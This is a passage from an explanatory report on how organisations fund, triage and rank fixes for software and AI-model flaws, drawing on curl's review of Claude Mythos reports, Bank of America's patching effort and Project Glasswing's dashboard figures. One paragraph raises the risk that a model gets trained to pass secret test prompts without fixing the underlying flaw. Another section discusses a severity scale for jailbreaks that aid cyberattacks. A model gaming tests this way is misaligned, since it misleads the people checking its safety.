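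Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team would have received less than many people assumed, because the pledge covered 20 per cent of only the computing power secured by mid-2023, to be used over four years. A company that has secured 100 units when it makes such a promise owes the team 20 units in total. Once the company has 400 units, those 20 are only 5 per cent of its computing power. An organisation that makes a similar pledge should state what total the percentage refers to and over what period. It should also name someone who can release the computing power when a product team wants the same machines, since a team that has to ask for its share each time has little assurance of getting it.

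Staff budgets can disappear too. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, notes that this came just after OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. OpenAI may have given the team's work to other people, so the report does not show that the assessments stopped, but a headcount from the year before would have been a poor guide to who was doing them.

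Headcounts are hard to compare between AI companies because companies define safety staff differently. One may count everyone who trains a model to refuse harmful requests, while another counts only the people who test for catastrophic risks. Someone judging a company should ask how many people look for flaws and how many have time set aside to fix them. It also helps to ask how much computing power the safety staff actually used last quarter and how many of their requests for it the company refused.

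### Bank of America's contractors

Bank of America paid for about 1,000 outside contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help fix flaws that AI models had exposed in its systems. They joined roughly 3,000 technical staff already working on the problem, according to Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*. The models included Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic unveiled it in April 2026 and at first gave access only to approved partners. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, described the repair effort in a CNBC interview on 14 October.

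The cost is less clear than the headcount. Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026) attributes hundreds of millions of dollars in third-quarter expenses to the patching. But Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reports that the sum Moynihan gave also covered work on the bank's anti-money-laundering controls. Neely (2026), in *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt*, quotes Moynihan's figure as "a couple hundred million dollars plus" and adds that the bank did not say how much of it was due to flaws found by AI. Much of the money probably went to things other than the contractors, since $200 million would be $200,000 per contractor for three months.

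Hiring contractors let the bank add a third to its repair staff within months without moving developers off their normal work. The contractors are consultants outside the permanent headcount, so the bank can also let them go easily. Temporary staff make sense if the bank only has to clear a backlog of old flaws once, which Neely thinks is possible. If AI models keep finding new flaws at the same rate, the bank will need the capacity permanently, and contractors who leave will take their knowledge of its systems with them.

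Spending on repairs can also cause damage if it pays only for writing patches. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) links to reporting that suggested the rush to patch was breaking things. A fixing budget therefore has to include people who test patches before release and someone who can quickly reverse a patch that goes wrong.

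Neely points out that many of the flaws had been in the bank's own software and its vendors' software for years. Who pays to repair the vendors' software depends on contracts between customers and vendors, most of which were signed before anyone expected AI to find so many flaws. A customer with a weak contract may have to pay for protection around a flawed product until the vendor repairs it.

### Four ways to fund fixes

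Bank of America found the money after the flaws were discovered. A company can also decide in advance where the time for fixes will come from.

The simplest method is to reserve a fixed share of engineering time, such as one day a week, for known flaws. Developers then don't have to argue for each repair, and managers can plan features around the remaining time. The share is arbitrary, since a new product may need far less than a fifth of its developers' time and an old one far more. Managers also tend to use the reserved time for other work before a launch, when the team is busiest, and developers may fill it with ordinary maintenance they would have done anyway. The reserve will hold only if someone outside the product team sees how the hours were used and can object.

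A central repair team does permanently what Bank of America did with contractors. It suits flaws that recur in many products, such as an outdated component, because the same people can repair them all and get faster each time. It can also help a product whose original developers have left. But its members don't know each product's code well, and the developers who do must still review the change. Product teams may also become careless if they learn that somebody else will fix their flaws. With AI models, a central team can usually maintain filters for every product, but it can't retrain a model unless it also controls the data and computing power.

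Charging repairs, and perhaps testing, to the budget of the product that caused the flaw deals with that carelessness, because a manager who saves money by skipping checks pays for it later. But it also gives the manager a reason to dispute findings, argue down their severity and keep testers away. Charging therefore works best where the product team can't change severity ratings, such as those set by Chromium's security team, or refuse tests. It is also hard to charge fairly when several products share a component or a model. If a customer-service chatbot gives dangerous advice, the cause may be the underlying model, the chatbot's instructions or the documents it searched, and the three teams involved could argue about who should pay for longer than the repair would take.

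The strictest method is to stop work on new features when flaws pass an agreed limit. Google's engineers use a version of this, called an *error budget*, to keep online services running. The product's managers and the engineers responsible for reliability agree on a target, such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks is allowed to fail up to 1,000 of them. While any of the budget remains, the product team can release changes as fast as it likes.

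Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) includes a sample error budget policy. If a service has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent problems, until the service meets its target again. If the two sides disagree about how to apply the policy, they take the dispute to the chief technology officer. Because the product team accepts the limit before it knows which launch will be delayed, the engineers do not have to persuade it each time. The product team also has to consider delays in its own planning, because a careless release this week may hold up next week's.

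This method suits safety flaws less well than outages, because outages happen whether or not anyone looks for them, while the number of known flaws depends heavily on how hard people look. A limit on open findings would therefore punish a team for letting in good testers, and a new AI tool could find enough flaws to push an unchanged product over the limit overnight. A better trigger is the number of serious findings past their deadline, because the product team can lower it by fixing them and gains less from discouraging tests. The team may still press for lower severity ratings or longer deadlines, so someone else has to set both.

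For a model flaw, a company could set a maximum failure rate on a fixed set of test prompts, which is close to Google's original idea. The testers would have to keep the prompts secret from the people who train the model, who might otherwise train it to pass the test without fixing the flaw on other prompts. Allowing some failures is reasonable for flaws that do limited harm each time, such as a rude answer, but makes no sense for a flaw that could cause a disaster the first time someone exploits it.

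Halting feature work is expensive, and not every developer it frees can repair a security flaw. However, it is the only one of these methods that funds both repairs and delay. Microsoft did something similar on a large scale in early 2002, when it stopped most new work on Windows for about two months so that developers could find and fix security flaws. That was a single decision by the company's top management, made when its reputation for security was poor.

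A company can combine these methods. It might reserve a modest share of time for routine repairs, keep a small central team for shared components, and halt feature work only when serious findings are overdue. Charging product teams should come last, because it does harm wherever a team can still influence which flaws the finders look for.

### Duties to pay for safety work

Outside rules increasingly call for AI companies to staff and fund safety work, but the companies decide how much. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) applies to the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act treats as a possible source of large-scale harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are law whether or not a company signs, and following the code is one way to show that it meets them.

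Signatories to the code agree to define who is responsible for these risks at each level of the company. Their management bodies must then oversee whether those people have resources appropriate to the risks, including staff, money, information and computing power. This oversight covers the people who manage and reduce the risks as well as those who measure them, so it can extend to the budget for fixing flaws. Under the code, the teams that test models should also have enough time, computing power and engineering support.

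The word "appropriate" is the weak point because the code sets no minimum headcount or share of spending or computing power, so the company makes the first judgement. A fixed percentage would be easier to check, but it would suit some companies badly, and OpenAI's pledge shows how much can depend on what it is a percentage of. A regulator could test a company's judgement by comparing what the safety staff requested with what they received.

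In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026 with the signatures of six AI companies, and its title uses his preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

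- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has remedied the problems it identified
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company remedies the problems

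The accord had no dates at first. In December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

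None of these dated commitments sets a size or a budget for the internal team. A company could meet the December deadline by giving a new title to people it already employs. If it picked developers who had been repairing flaws, it would be moving people from making repairs to checking on them.

The accord does at least require both the internal team and the board committee to follow up on whether the company fixed the flaws found. The team will probably be the first to notice that repairs are late, but it is unlikely to control the product teams' schedules. The board can tell the chief executive to find the money or accept a later launch, provided its reports list both the number of problems found and the number of engineers available to fix them.

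## Turning a report into a ticket with an owner and a deadline

Before developers can use the time their company has set aside for repairs, someone has to turn each report into a ticket with a severity rating, an owner, a deadline and a way to tell when the flaw is gone.

### What goes on the ticket

Triage staff begin by reproducing the flaw, because a developer who can't trigger it can't tell whether a fix worked. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of phones, cars and other devices. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he advises people who report flaws to start with a few sentences in their own words about what goes wrong and what harm it does, and to attach a script that triggers the flaw. They should also name the affected versions and, if they can, propose a patch.

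Next, triage staff write down whom the flaw could harm and what an attacker would already need to have. Leaving this out can distort later steps. Claude Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that runs long business processes, as critical because an attacker could control others' workflows. The program's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

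The severity rating should follow a written scale. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rates a flaw as low if it is truly hard or unlikely to be exploited, and as critical if it lets a remote attacker with no account take over a system in a common configuration without any help from the user. The policy also lists problems that the team does not treat as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks and attacks by someone who already controls the machine, which saves the team from repeating the same argument with every new reporter.

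Triage staff then look for duplicates. Linking a duplicate to the original ticket is better than deleting it, because a second independent report suggests that attackers could find the flaw too. Dozens of different prompts may expose the same harmful tendency in a model. Staff can group these prompts under one ticket but should keep every prompt for testing the fix.

The owner has to be someone who can change the product. A simple test is to ask the proposed owner whose permission they would need to put a fix into the next release. If they name someone, that person belongs on the ticket too.

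The company should set the deadline according to the flaw's severity and count it from the day the report arrived, so that slow triage doesn't give the product team extra time. Deadlines also have to allow time for careful work. On 15 September 2026 curl's security team received a report of a serious flaw in how curl uploads files, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It decided against going faster because a rushed fix might have caused new problems.

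The ticket should define "done" before anyone starts work. For a code flaw, the definition can be a test that fails before the change and passes after it, in a version that users can install. For a model flaw, it has to be a maximum number of failures in a stated number of trials. Without this definition, a developer may try the original prompt once, get a harmless answer and close the ticket.

### Four ways to rank findings

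A team with more tickets than time has to put them in order. Security teams mostly use four public systems, which measure different things.

| System | What it measures | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage that does | A score from 0 to 10, with 9 and above critical | In the basic score, whether anyone is attacking, and how much the product matters to its user |
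| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | The chance that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days | A probability | How much damage they would do |
| KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities), a US government list | Whether attackers have already used the flaw | On the list or not | Flaws that attackers use without anyone noticing |
| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | How urgently a particular organisation should respond | An action | Any finer ranking within the same action |

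To reach a CVSS score, an analyst answers fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether the attack exposes confidential data. A formula turns the answers into a number. SSVC has no formula. The analyst follows a decision tree, and each branch ends in an instruction. In the version from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the analyst considers four things:

1. whether attackers are using the flaw
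2. whether they could automate the attack
3. whether it gives them partial or total control
4. how much the organisation's work and the public's well-being depend on the product

The mildest outcome is "Track", which means installing the fix with the normal updates. "Track*" is for flaws that need closer watching. "Attend" means involving a supervisor and fixing the flaw sooner than the normal updates would. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

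Two flaws that Claude models found show how much the choice of system matters. Anthropic (2026) lists one in Ghost, a website publishing program, with a CVSS score of 9.1. It lets a visitor without an account read the site's database. The other, in the chat program Rocket.Chat, scores 9.8 because it lets an attacker bypass the login and become an administrator. A company that uses both programs and sorts by CVSS would fix Rocket.Chat first.

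By 9 November 2026, however, attackers had used the Ghost flaw. It was one of only two exploited flaws among the 442 credited to Anthropic, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). (VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, keeps its own list of exploited flaws, separate from the government's.)

Suppose that both programs support the company's work without being essential to it, and that nobody has published a working attack on Rocket.Chat. Attackers could probably automate either attack, since neither requires an account. The Ghost flaw gives only partial control, because the attacker can only read data. CISA's tree gives "Attend" for Ghost and "Track" for Rocket.Chat, so the order is reversed. Before the attacks on Ghost began, the tree would have given "Track" for it too, even though its CVSS score was already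 9.1. If the stolen data included an administrator's password, the analyst might rate the control as total, which would raise the outcome to "Act".

A curl flaw at the other end of the scale could hide an impostor server, but only in an unusual build of the program and only if the user had switched off the normal check. GCVE's *No QUIC certificate pinning with GnuTLS* (2026), a database record, lists CISA's answers as no exploitation, no automation and partial impact, which lead to "Track" however important the product is. GCVE's *No QUIC certificate pinning with wolfSSL* (2025) records that a closely related curl flaw had an EPSS probability of about 0.3 per cent in September 2026, lower than that of roughly 78 per cent of scored flaws.

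A product's maker can't use EPSS or the KEV list to rank a new private report. EPSS only scores flaws that already have a public identifier, called a CVE number, and the KEV list depends on evidence of attacks, which comes late. The maker has to start with severity and its own knowledge of who uses the product. SSVC includes a separate decision tree for suppliers, with outcomes that range from deferring the fix to pulling in staff from other work.

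Curl does not use CVSS. Its team considers the system broken because the score often fails to reflect all the factors that matter, and finds choosing between four severity levels hard enough. The drawback is that outsiders can't recalculate a rating and have to rely on the team's explanation. Some outsiders assign CVSS scores to curl's flaws anyway.

### Five "confirmed" flaws in curl

In May 2026 Stenberg received a report by Claude Mythos on about 178,000 lines of curl's code. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but no person had confirmed them. Curl's security team spent several hours reviewing the list and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were documented behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, almost all of them real.

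After a single scan in May, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". One scan was too little evidence to judge what such tools could find. A researcher at Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find the upload flaw that brought forward curl's release in September. The flaw was one of the worst in the program for a long time.

Reports kept arriving, and even a mistaken one could take hours to assess. Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has therefore had finders post flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, where its developers work, and report only high and critical ones privately on HackerOne. Over the previous few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90 per cent of submissions below high severity.

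Each public report first gets a label marking it for assessment. The maintainers then replace the label with "none", "low" or "medium", and anyone who disagrees can argue for a different rating. Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share the work. He also accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, because they can read about them before a fixed version comes out.

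The new procedure soon had a hard test. On 5 November an automated email from Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities at once, after curl had signed up for the company's scanner. Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium and 44 as low. Stenberg submitted them over several days to spare his colleagues. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
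| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The proposed patch for the last one would have created the very flaw it was supposed to remove.

Only 11 per cent of the reports in this batch described a vulnerability, but 91 per cent described something that needed fixing. VulnCheck used an interim count to question Anthropic's figure that 94 per cent of findings checked by outside firms were valid. At that point, curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if the maintainers don't regard it as a security problem. Curl had also just raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some reports that it now called bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

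The wrong label still made extra work for the maintainers, who had to assess 45 security claims to find five vulnerabilities. Stenberg said the AI-written reports were far too long. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open when he wrote about the batch.

### Disputes over severity

AI systems that find flaws in code tend to rate them as more severe than the code's maintainers do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, provides the most widely quoted figures. It uses Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

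Part of this gap comes from how Anthropic chose the findings. Anthropic reported that by May, Mythos had put only about 27 per cent of its candidates (6,202 of 23,019) in the top two levels, but the company prioritises those when it sends findings to maintainers. So the 91.5 per cent does not mean that Claude rates nearly everything as serious. Selecting the highest ratings also selects those that are too high by mistake, so reviewers would lower some of them even if the model had no general tendency to exaggerate.

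In a smaller comparison, published by Help Net Security, the software supply chain company Echo checked Mythos's ratings of 27 published flaws from the same project against those of independent scorers and the affected maintainers. Only one of the eight flaws that Mythos had rated critical kept that rating. The ratings disagreed in 14 cases. Mythos's was too high in 13 of them and too low in one, which concerned the data-processing tool jq. A team that began with the flaws Mythos rated critical would have spent most of that effort on less severe ones.

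Mythos rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage program, as critical. An outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO's maintainers rated it medium because an attacker would need one of the system's most powerful credentials and could then only read data. One possible reason for the difference is that a model that studies the source code may lack information about how people install the program or who holds its keys.

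Maintainers know this better, but they aren't neutral, because a lower rating means less urgent work and less embarrassment for them. Stenberg gives a more respectable reason for caution, which is that each published curl vulnerability creates work for security teams around the world. Human finders exaggerate as well. In another post on daniel.haxx.se, he writes that researchers normally consider a flaw several degrees worse than curl's team does, and that the team sometimes sets the rating against the researchers' wishes.

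A dispute of this kind reached MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, in February 2026. A reporter wanted a CVE number for a mistake in how curl checked a website's certificate. Curl's team had refused because the mistake mattered only for addresses beginning with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system does not allow, and the attacker would almost always need access to the victim's machine. MITRE asked for the team's reasons three times and ruled in its favour on 24 June. Curl had fixed the mistake in December 2025, before the reporter complained, so the ruling made no difference to users.

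Companies can copy this by starting on the fix while staff still disagree about the flaw's rating. The ticket should show the finder's rating, the product team's rating and the facts they disagree on, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Someone responsible for neither the finding nor the release date can then decide the rating.

### What a report on an AI model needs

Because a model flaw may appear in only one answer out of hundreds, the report needs the exact prompts, the number of attempts, the number of failures, and the rule for what counted as a failure. It also needs the model version and any standing instructions or settings, because a prompt that works on the version in an app can fail on the one developers use directly.

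Suppose a chatbot fails in 3 of 1,000 trials. If it answers 100,000 questions a day about what film to watch, and it fails by recommending films the service doesn't have, it will annoy about 300 users a day. This minor flaw can wait for the next model. If it answers 2,000 questions a day from parents about how much medicine to give a child, and it fails by recommending dangerous overdoses, it will do so about six times a day. That is grave enough to switch the feature off at once, even though it affects far fewer people.

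Three failures are also a small number from which to estimate a rate. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.9 per cent, which for the medicine chatbot means between one and 17 overdoses a day. And the average can conceal a group at much higher risk. If only 30 of the 1,000 questions were about babies, and all three failures were among them, the chatbot fails for babies one time in ten. A ticket for this flaw might look like this:

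| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The chatbot gives parents a dose that is too high for a baby |
| Evidence | 3 failures in 1,000 answers, all among the 30 about babies; a pharmacist judged every answer; prompts and answers attached |
| System | Model and version, standing instructions, settings, website or app, date of the test |
| Who could come to harm | Children under one |
| Severity | Critical, set by the safety team |
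| Immediate measure | The product manager turns off answers about doses today |
| Lasting fix | The head of the model team, within 30 days |
| Done when | 3,000 new answers about babies contain no overdose |

By the 3/*p* rule for rare failures, 3,000 answers without a failure would suggest a failure rate below one in 1,000. Whether that is low enough to turn the feature back on is a separate decision.

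Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues proposed a standard report for AI flaws in their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The form uses common elements from software security to help recipients reproduce and sort flaws. The team also called for legal protection for good-faith testers and a central body to pass reports between companies, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Appel explained that a flaw in one model often exists in others built on similar data or designs.

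AI companies have helped to develop this idea but have mostly kept their own forms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems and draws on consultations with 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and, because laws differ, where the user is. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. The three companies' forms covered between 8 and 12 kinds of information, while FLARE-AI, the free reporting system the researchers built, covers 22. Only six of its fields are compulsory, because people reporting flaws give up on long forms. It can send one report to several organisations, some of which had already agreed to take part, whereas the three companies' forms accept reports only about their own systems.

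Many other companies are further behind. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The usual severity scales don't suit model flaws well either. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and Quartz (2026) reported that it was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four things:

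- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily attackers can find it

The total places the jailbreak on one of five levels, from informational to critical. Reviewers may raise the level if the formula misses something, but they may not lower it. This protects the finder from later bargaining over the level.

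A rating on this scale can go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, such a jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Tickets should therefore show the date of the rating, and someone should review the rating if the ticket stays open for long.

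### Tickets that lead nowhere

Flaws that several companies share are especially likely to have no owner. Researchers repeatedly came to Longpre and colleagues with flaws that affected more than one AI developer and asked where to report them. They often had to fill in a separate form for each company, because recipients don't normally pass reports on. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) likewise directs finders to report such a flaw to every affected organisation themselves. Inside a company, the equivalent is a flaw in a component that many products use. Making the head of triage the owner until somebody else accepts the ticket at least gives one person a reason to keep asking who will take it.

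A ticket can go to someone who can't make the repair. Suppose a retailer builds a chatbot on another company's model, and the chatbot insults customers who write in dialect. The retailer's developer can filter out the insults but can't retrain the model. If the developer adds a filter and closes the ticket, the insults will probably return in words the filter doesn't recognise. Two linked tickets work better, one for the filter, due in a few days, and one for the model, owned by whoever manages the supplier contract. The finding then stays open until both are done.

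A third dead end is closing the report as "not a security issue". At curl this does little harm, because the team's policy is to fix all known bugs, whether or not it classes them as security issues. In an AI company it may mean that nobody looks at the flaw again. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, eight excluded jailbreaks and three accepted them. Six excluded hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and one accepted them. Companies mostly argued that such flaws were expected behaviour or had no demonstrable effect on security, though some argued that nobody could reproduce them reliably.

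Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That is a good reason to keep a rude answer out of the security team's queue, since the user asked for it and nobody else saw it, but a much weaker reason to keep out an answer that helps the user attack somebody else. Even when the security team is right to refuse a finding, another team may need to deal with it, and a separate channel for such reports does not guarantee that the finding gets an owner. Whoever closes the ticket should name the team taking over the finding and get its agreement. If no team agrees, the company has in effect decided to leave the flaw unfixed, and someone with the authority to make that decision should sign it.

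## When findings arrive faster than fixes

A ticket with an owner and a deadline still has to wait if its owner has fifty other tickets. How long it waits depends on how many findings arrive each month, how many the developers close, and whether they can close more when the backlog grows.

Suppose a team fixes a tenth of its backlog every month. If *N* new findings arrive each month, the backlog stops growing at 10*N*, because the team is then fixing *N* findings a month, as many as arrive. With 200 new findings a month, the backlog settles at 2,000.

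Then a new AI tool raises the number of new findings to 600 a month. If the team keeps fixing a tenth of its backlog each month, the backlog after *t* months is 6,000 − 4,000 × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>, which approaches 6,000. If the team can make at most 200 fixes a month, the backlog grows by 400 every month without limit.

| Months after the rise | Backlog if the team fixes a tenth of it each month | Backlog if the team makes 200 fixes a month |
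|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 3,870 | 4,400 |
| 12 | 4,870 | 6,800 |
| 24 | 5,680 | 11,600 |

The middle column assumes that developers end up making almost 600 fixes a month, three times as many as before. They can do this only if managers add people or time, or if each fix takes less work. In the right-hand column, a finding that arrives after a year has 6,800 others ahead of it, and a team that takes them in order will need 34 months to reach it.

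Even a stable backlog contains old flaws. If every open finding has the same one-in-ten chance of a fix each month, 28 per cent of findings will still be open after a year. Known flaws left open for a year are usually called *security debt*.

### Old flaws in 1.6 million applications

The median organisation fixes about a tenth of its flaws each month, according to Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026). The institute, a research firm, analysed 1.6 million applications and 141.3 million raw findings from Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for flaws. Organisations took 243 days on average to get rid of half of their flaws, and 358 days to do the same for flaws in open-source and other third-party components.

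Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) reports that the share of organisations with security debt, meaning flaws left unfixed for a year, rose from 71 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent in 2025 and 82 per cent in 2026. The share with critical debt, meaning year-old flaws that are both severe and easy to exploit, rose from 46 to 50 to 60 per cent over the same years. Flaws became slightly less common overall in the latest year, so slow fixing is a more likely cause of the growing debt than worse code.

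All of this evidence comes from one vendor's customers, and the vendor gains if readers conclude that they need more scanning and automation. Raw findings can also include false alarms that nobody has dismissed. An organisation counts as having security debt if any of its flaws are more than a year old, which is probably true of almost every large company, so the 82 per cent figure is a poor guide to how large a company's backlog is.

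The same data suggest that a team could manage a growing backlog by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. About 11 per cent of findings were both severe and easy to exploit, or 68 of the 600 monthly findings in the example. A team that can make only 200 fixes a month could therefore fix all 68 and let the others wait. This would keep critical debt low, but in practice it is growing. One reason may be that two-thirds of it is in third-party components, where a company often has to wait for somebody else's fix or risk breaking its own product by updating.

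### Nine days or 43

Once developers release a fix, everyone who runs the software has to install it. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches measured how well more than 13,000 organisations did this for flaws that attackers are known to use, which the US government records on its KEV list. The organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43, the figure Atkinson quotes from the report.

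Blizine (2026) reports that organisations had partly fixed another 58 per cent and had not fixed 16 per cent at all. Partial fixes are useful, but an attacker may need only one machine that the organisation missed.

The figures cover November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that this was before the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, so organisations were already falling behind when it began.

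Qualys, a security company that supplied data for Verizon's report, gives a median of nine days for what looks like the same measure. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* counts each flaw on each machine separately, measures time from when a scanner first detects the flaw there, and includes only cases that somebody eventually closed.

Patching times can depend heavily on the unit counted. A company with the same flaw on 1,000 laptops might update 900 within nine days and the last 100, which staff rarely connect to the network, on day 60. The median time per laptop would be nine days or less, but the company would have taken 60 days to get rid of the flaw. Verizon's 43 days is a time to *full* patching, so it is probably closer to the second way of counting.

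Leaving out open cases also lowers the median, though not by much. They made up about 9 per cent of the latest year's records, so including them would probably raise the median by only a few days. Leaving them out can distort an average much more. Qualys' average time from detection to closure fell from 32.0 days to 23.6 in a year when the number of cases still open at the end rose from 10.7 million to 47.1 million. Some of that drop may exist only because the slowest cases had not yet closed and so were not counted.

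The share of cases still open after a fixed time avoids this problem, and it shows that organisations did worse than the year before. Four weeks after a flaw joined the KEV list, 35 per cent of cases were still open, up from 27 per cent. After 364 days, 9.0 per cent were still open, up from 5.1 per cent. The 9.0 per cent figure is probably a little too low, because Qualys had less time to track flaws that joined the list late in the year.

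Qualys' records grew almost eightfold in four years, yet the share still open a week after detection stayed between 58 and 64 per cent. Organisations therefore installed far more patches as the load grew, like the team in the table's middle column. One update can go out to thousands of machines with little extra work, but developers have to spend time writing a fix for each flaw, so the right-hand column is the more likely outcome for them.

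### Project Glasswing by the numbers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and, with six outside security firms, reports flaws to their maintainers. Anthropic's public dashboard showed these totals on 2 November 2026:

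| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside firm examined |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | Real flaws, including ones already known and ones the maintainer may choose not to fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 sent after review, and 3,225 sent directly without it |
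| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer responded |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers released a fix, whether or not users have installed it |

Most of the reported findings skipped the firms' review, some because maintainers had asked for everything at once. The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after their review. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so needed no report because the flaw was already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Anthropic also has the largest backlog, more than 30,000 candidates that no firm has reviewed. Maintainers had not patched about 4,500 reported findings.

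The dashboard covers only open-source software. It omits flaws that partners find and quietly fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws* reports more than 100,000 flaws for the whole project between April and July.

The earlier totals show that reports have grown much faster than patches. By 22 May, according to the dashboard text that Openwall (2026) reproduced, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. The number of patches reached 421 by early September and 629 by 2 November, a steady rate of roughly 100 a month. From May to November, reports rose by about 650 a month, even after Anthropic had removed duplicates from the total, and most of that growth seems to have come after the summer. Some of the newer reports will lead to patches later. So far,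 though, maintainers seem much more likely to be working at a fixed capacity than fixing a constant share of their backlog.

### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

In its November analysis, VulnCheck compared the 37,966 candidates with 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure". That would be a fix rate of 0.6 per cent.

VulnCheck took the 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a public list that carries a coded fingerprint of each finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. The ledger had 7,349 entries, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks them down:

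- 4,866 reported to maintainers
- 193 not yet reported
- 217 fixed
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn

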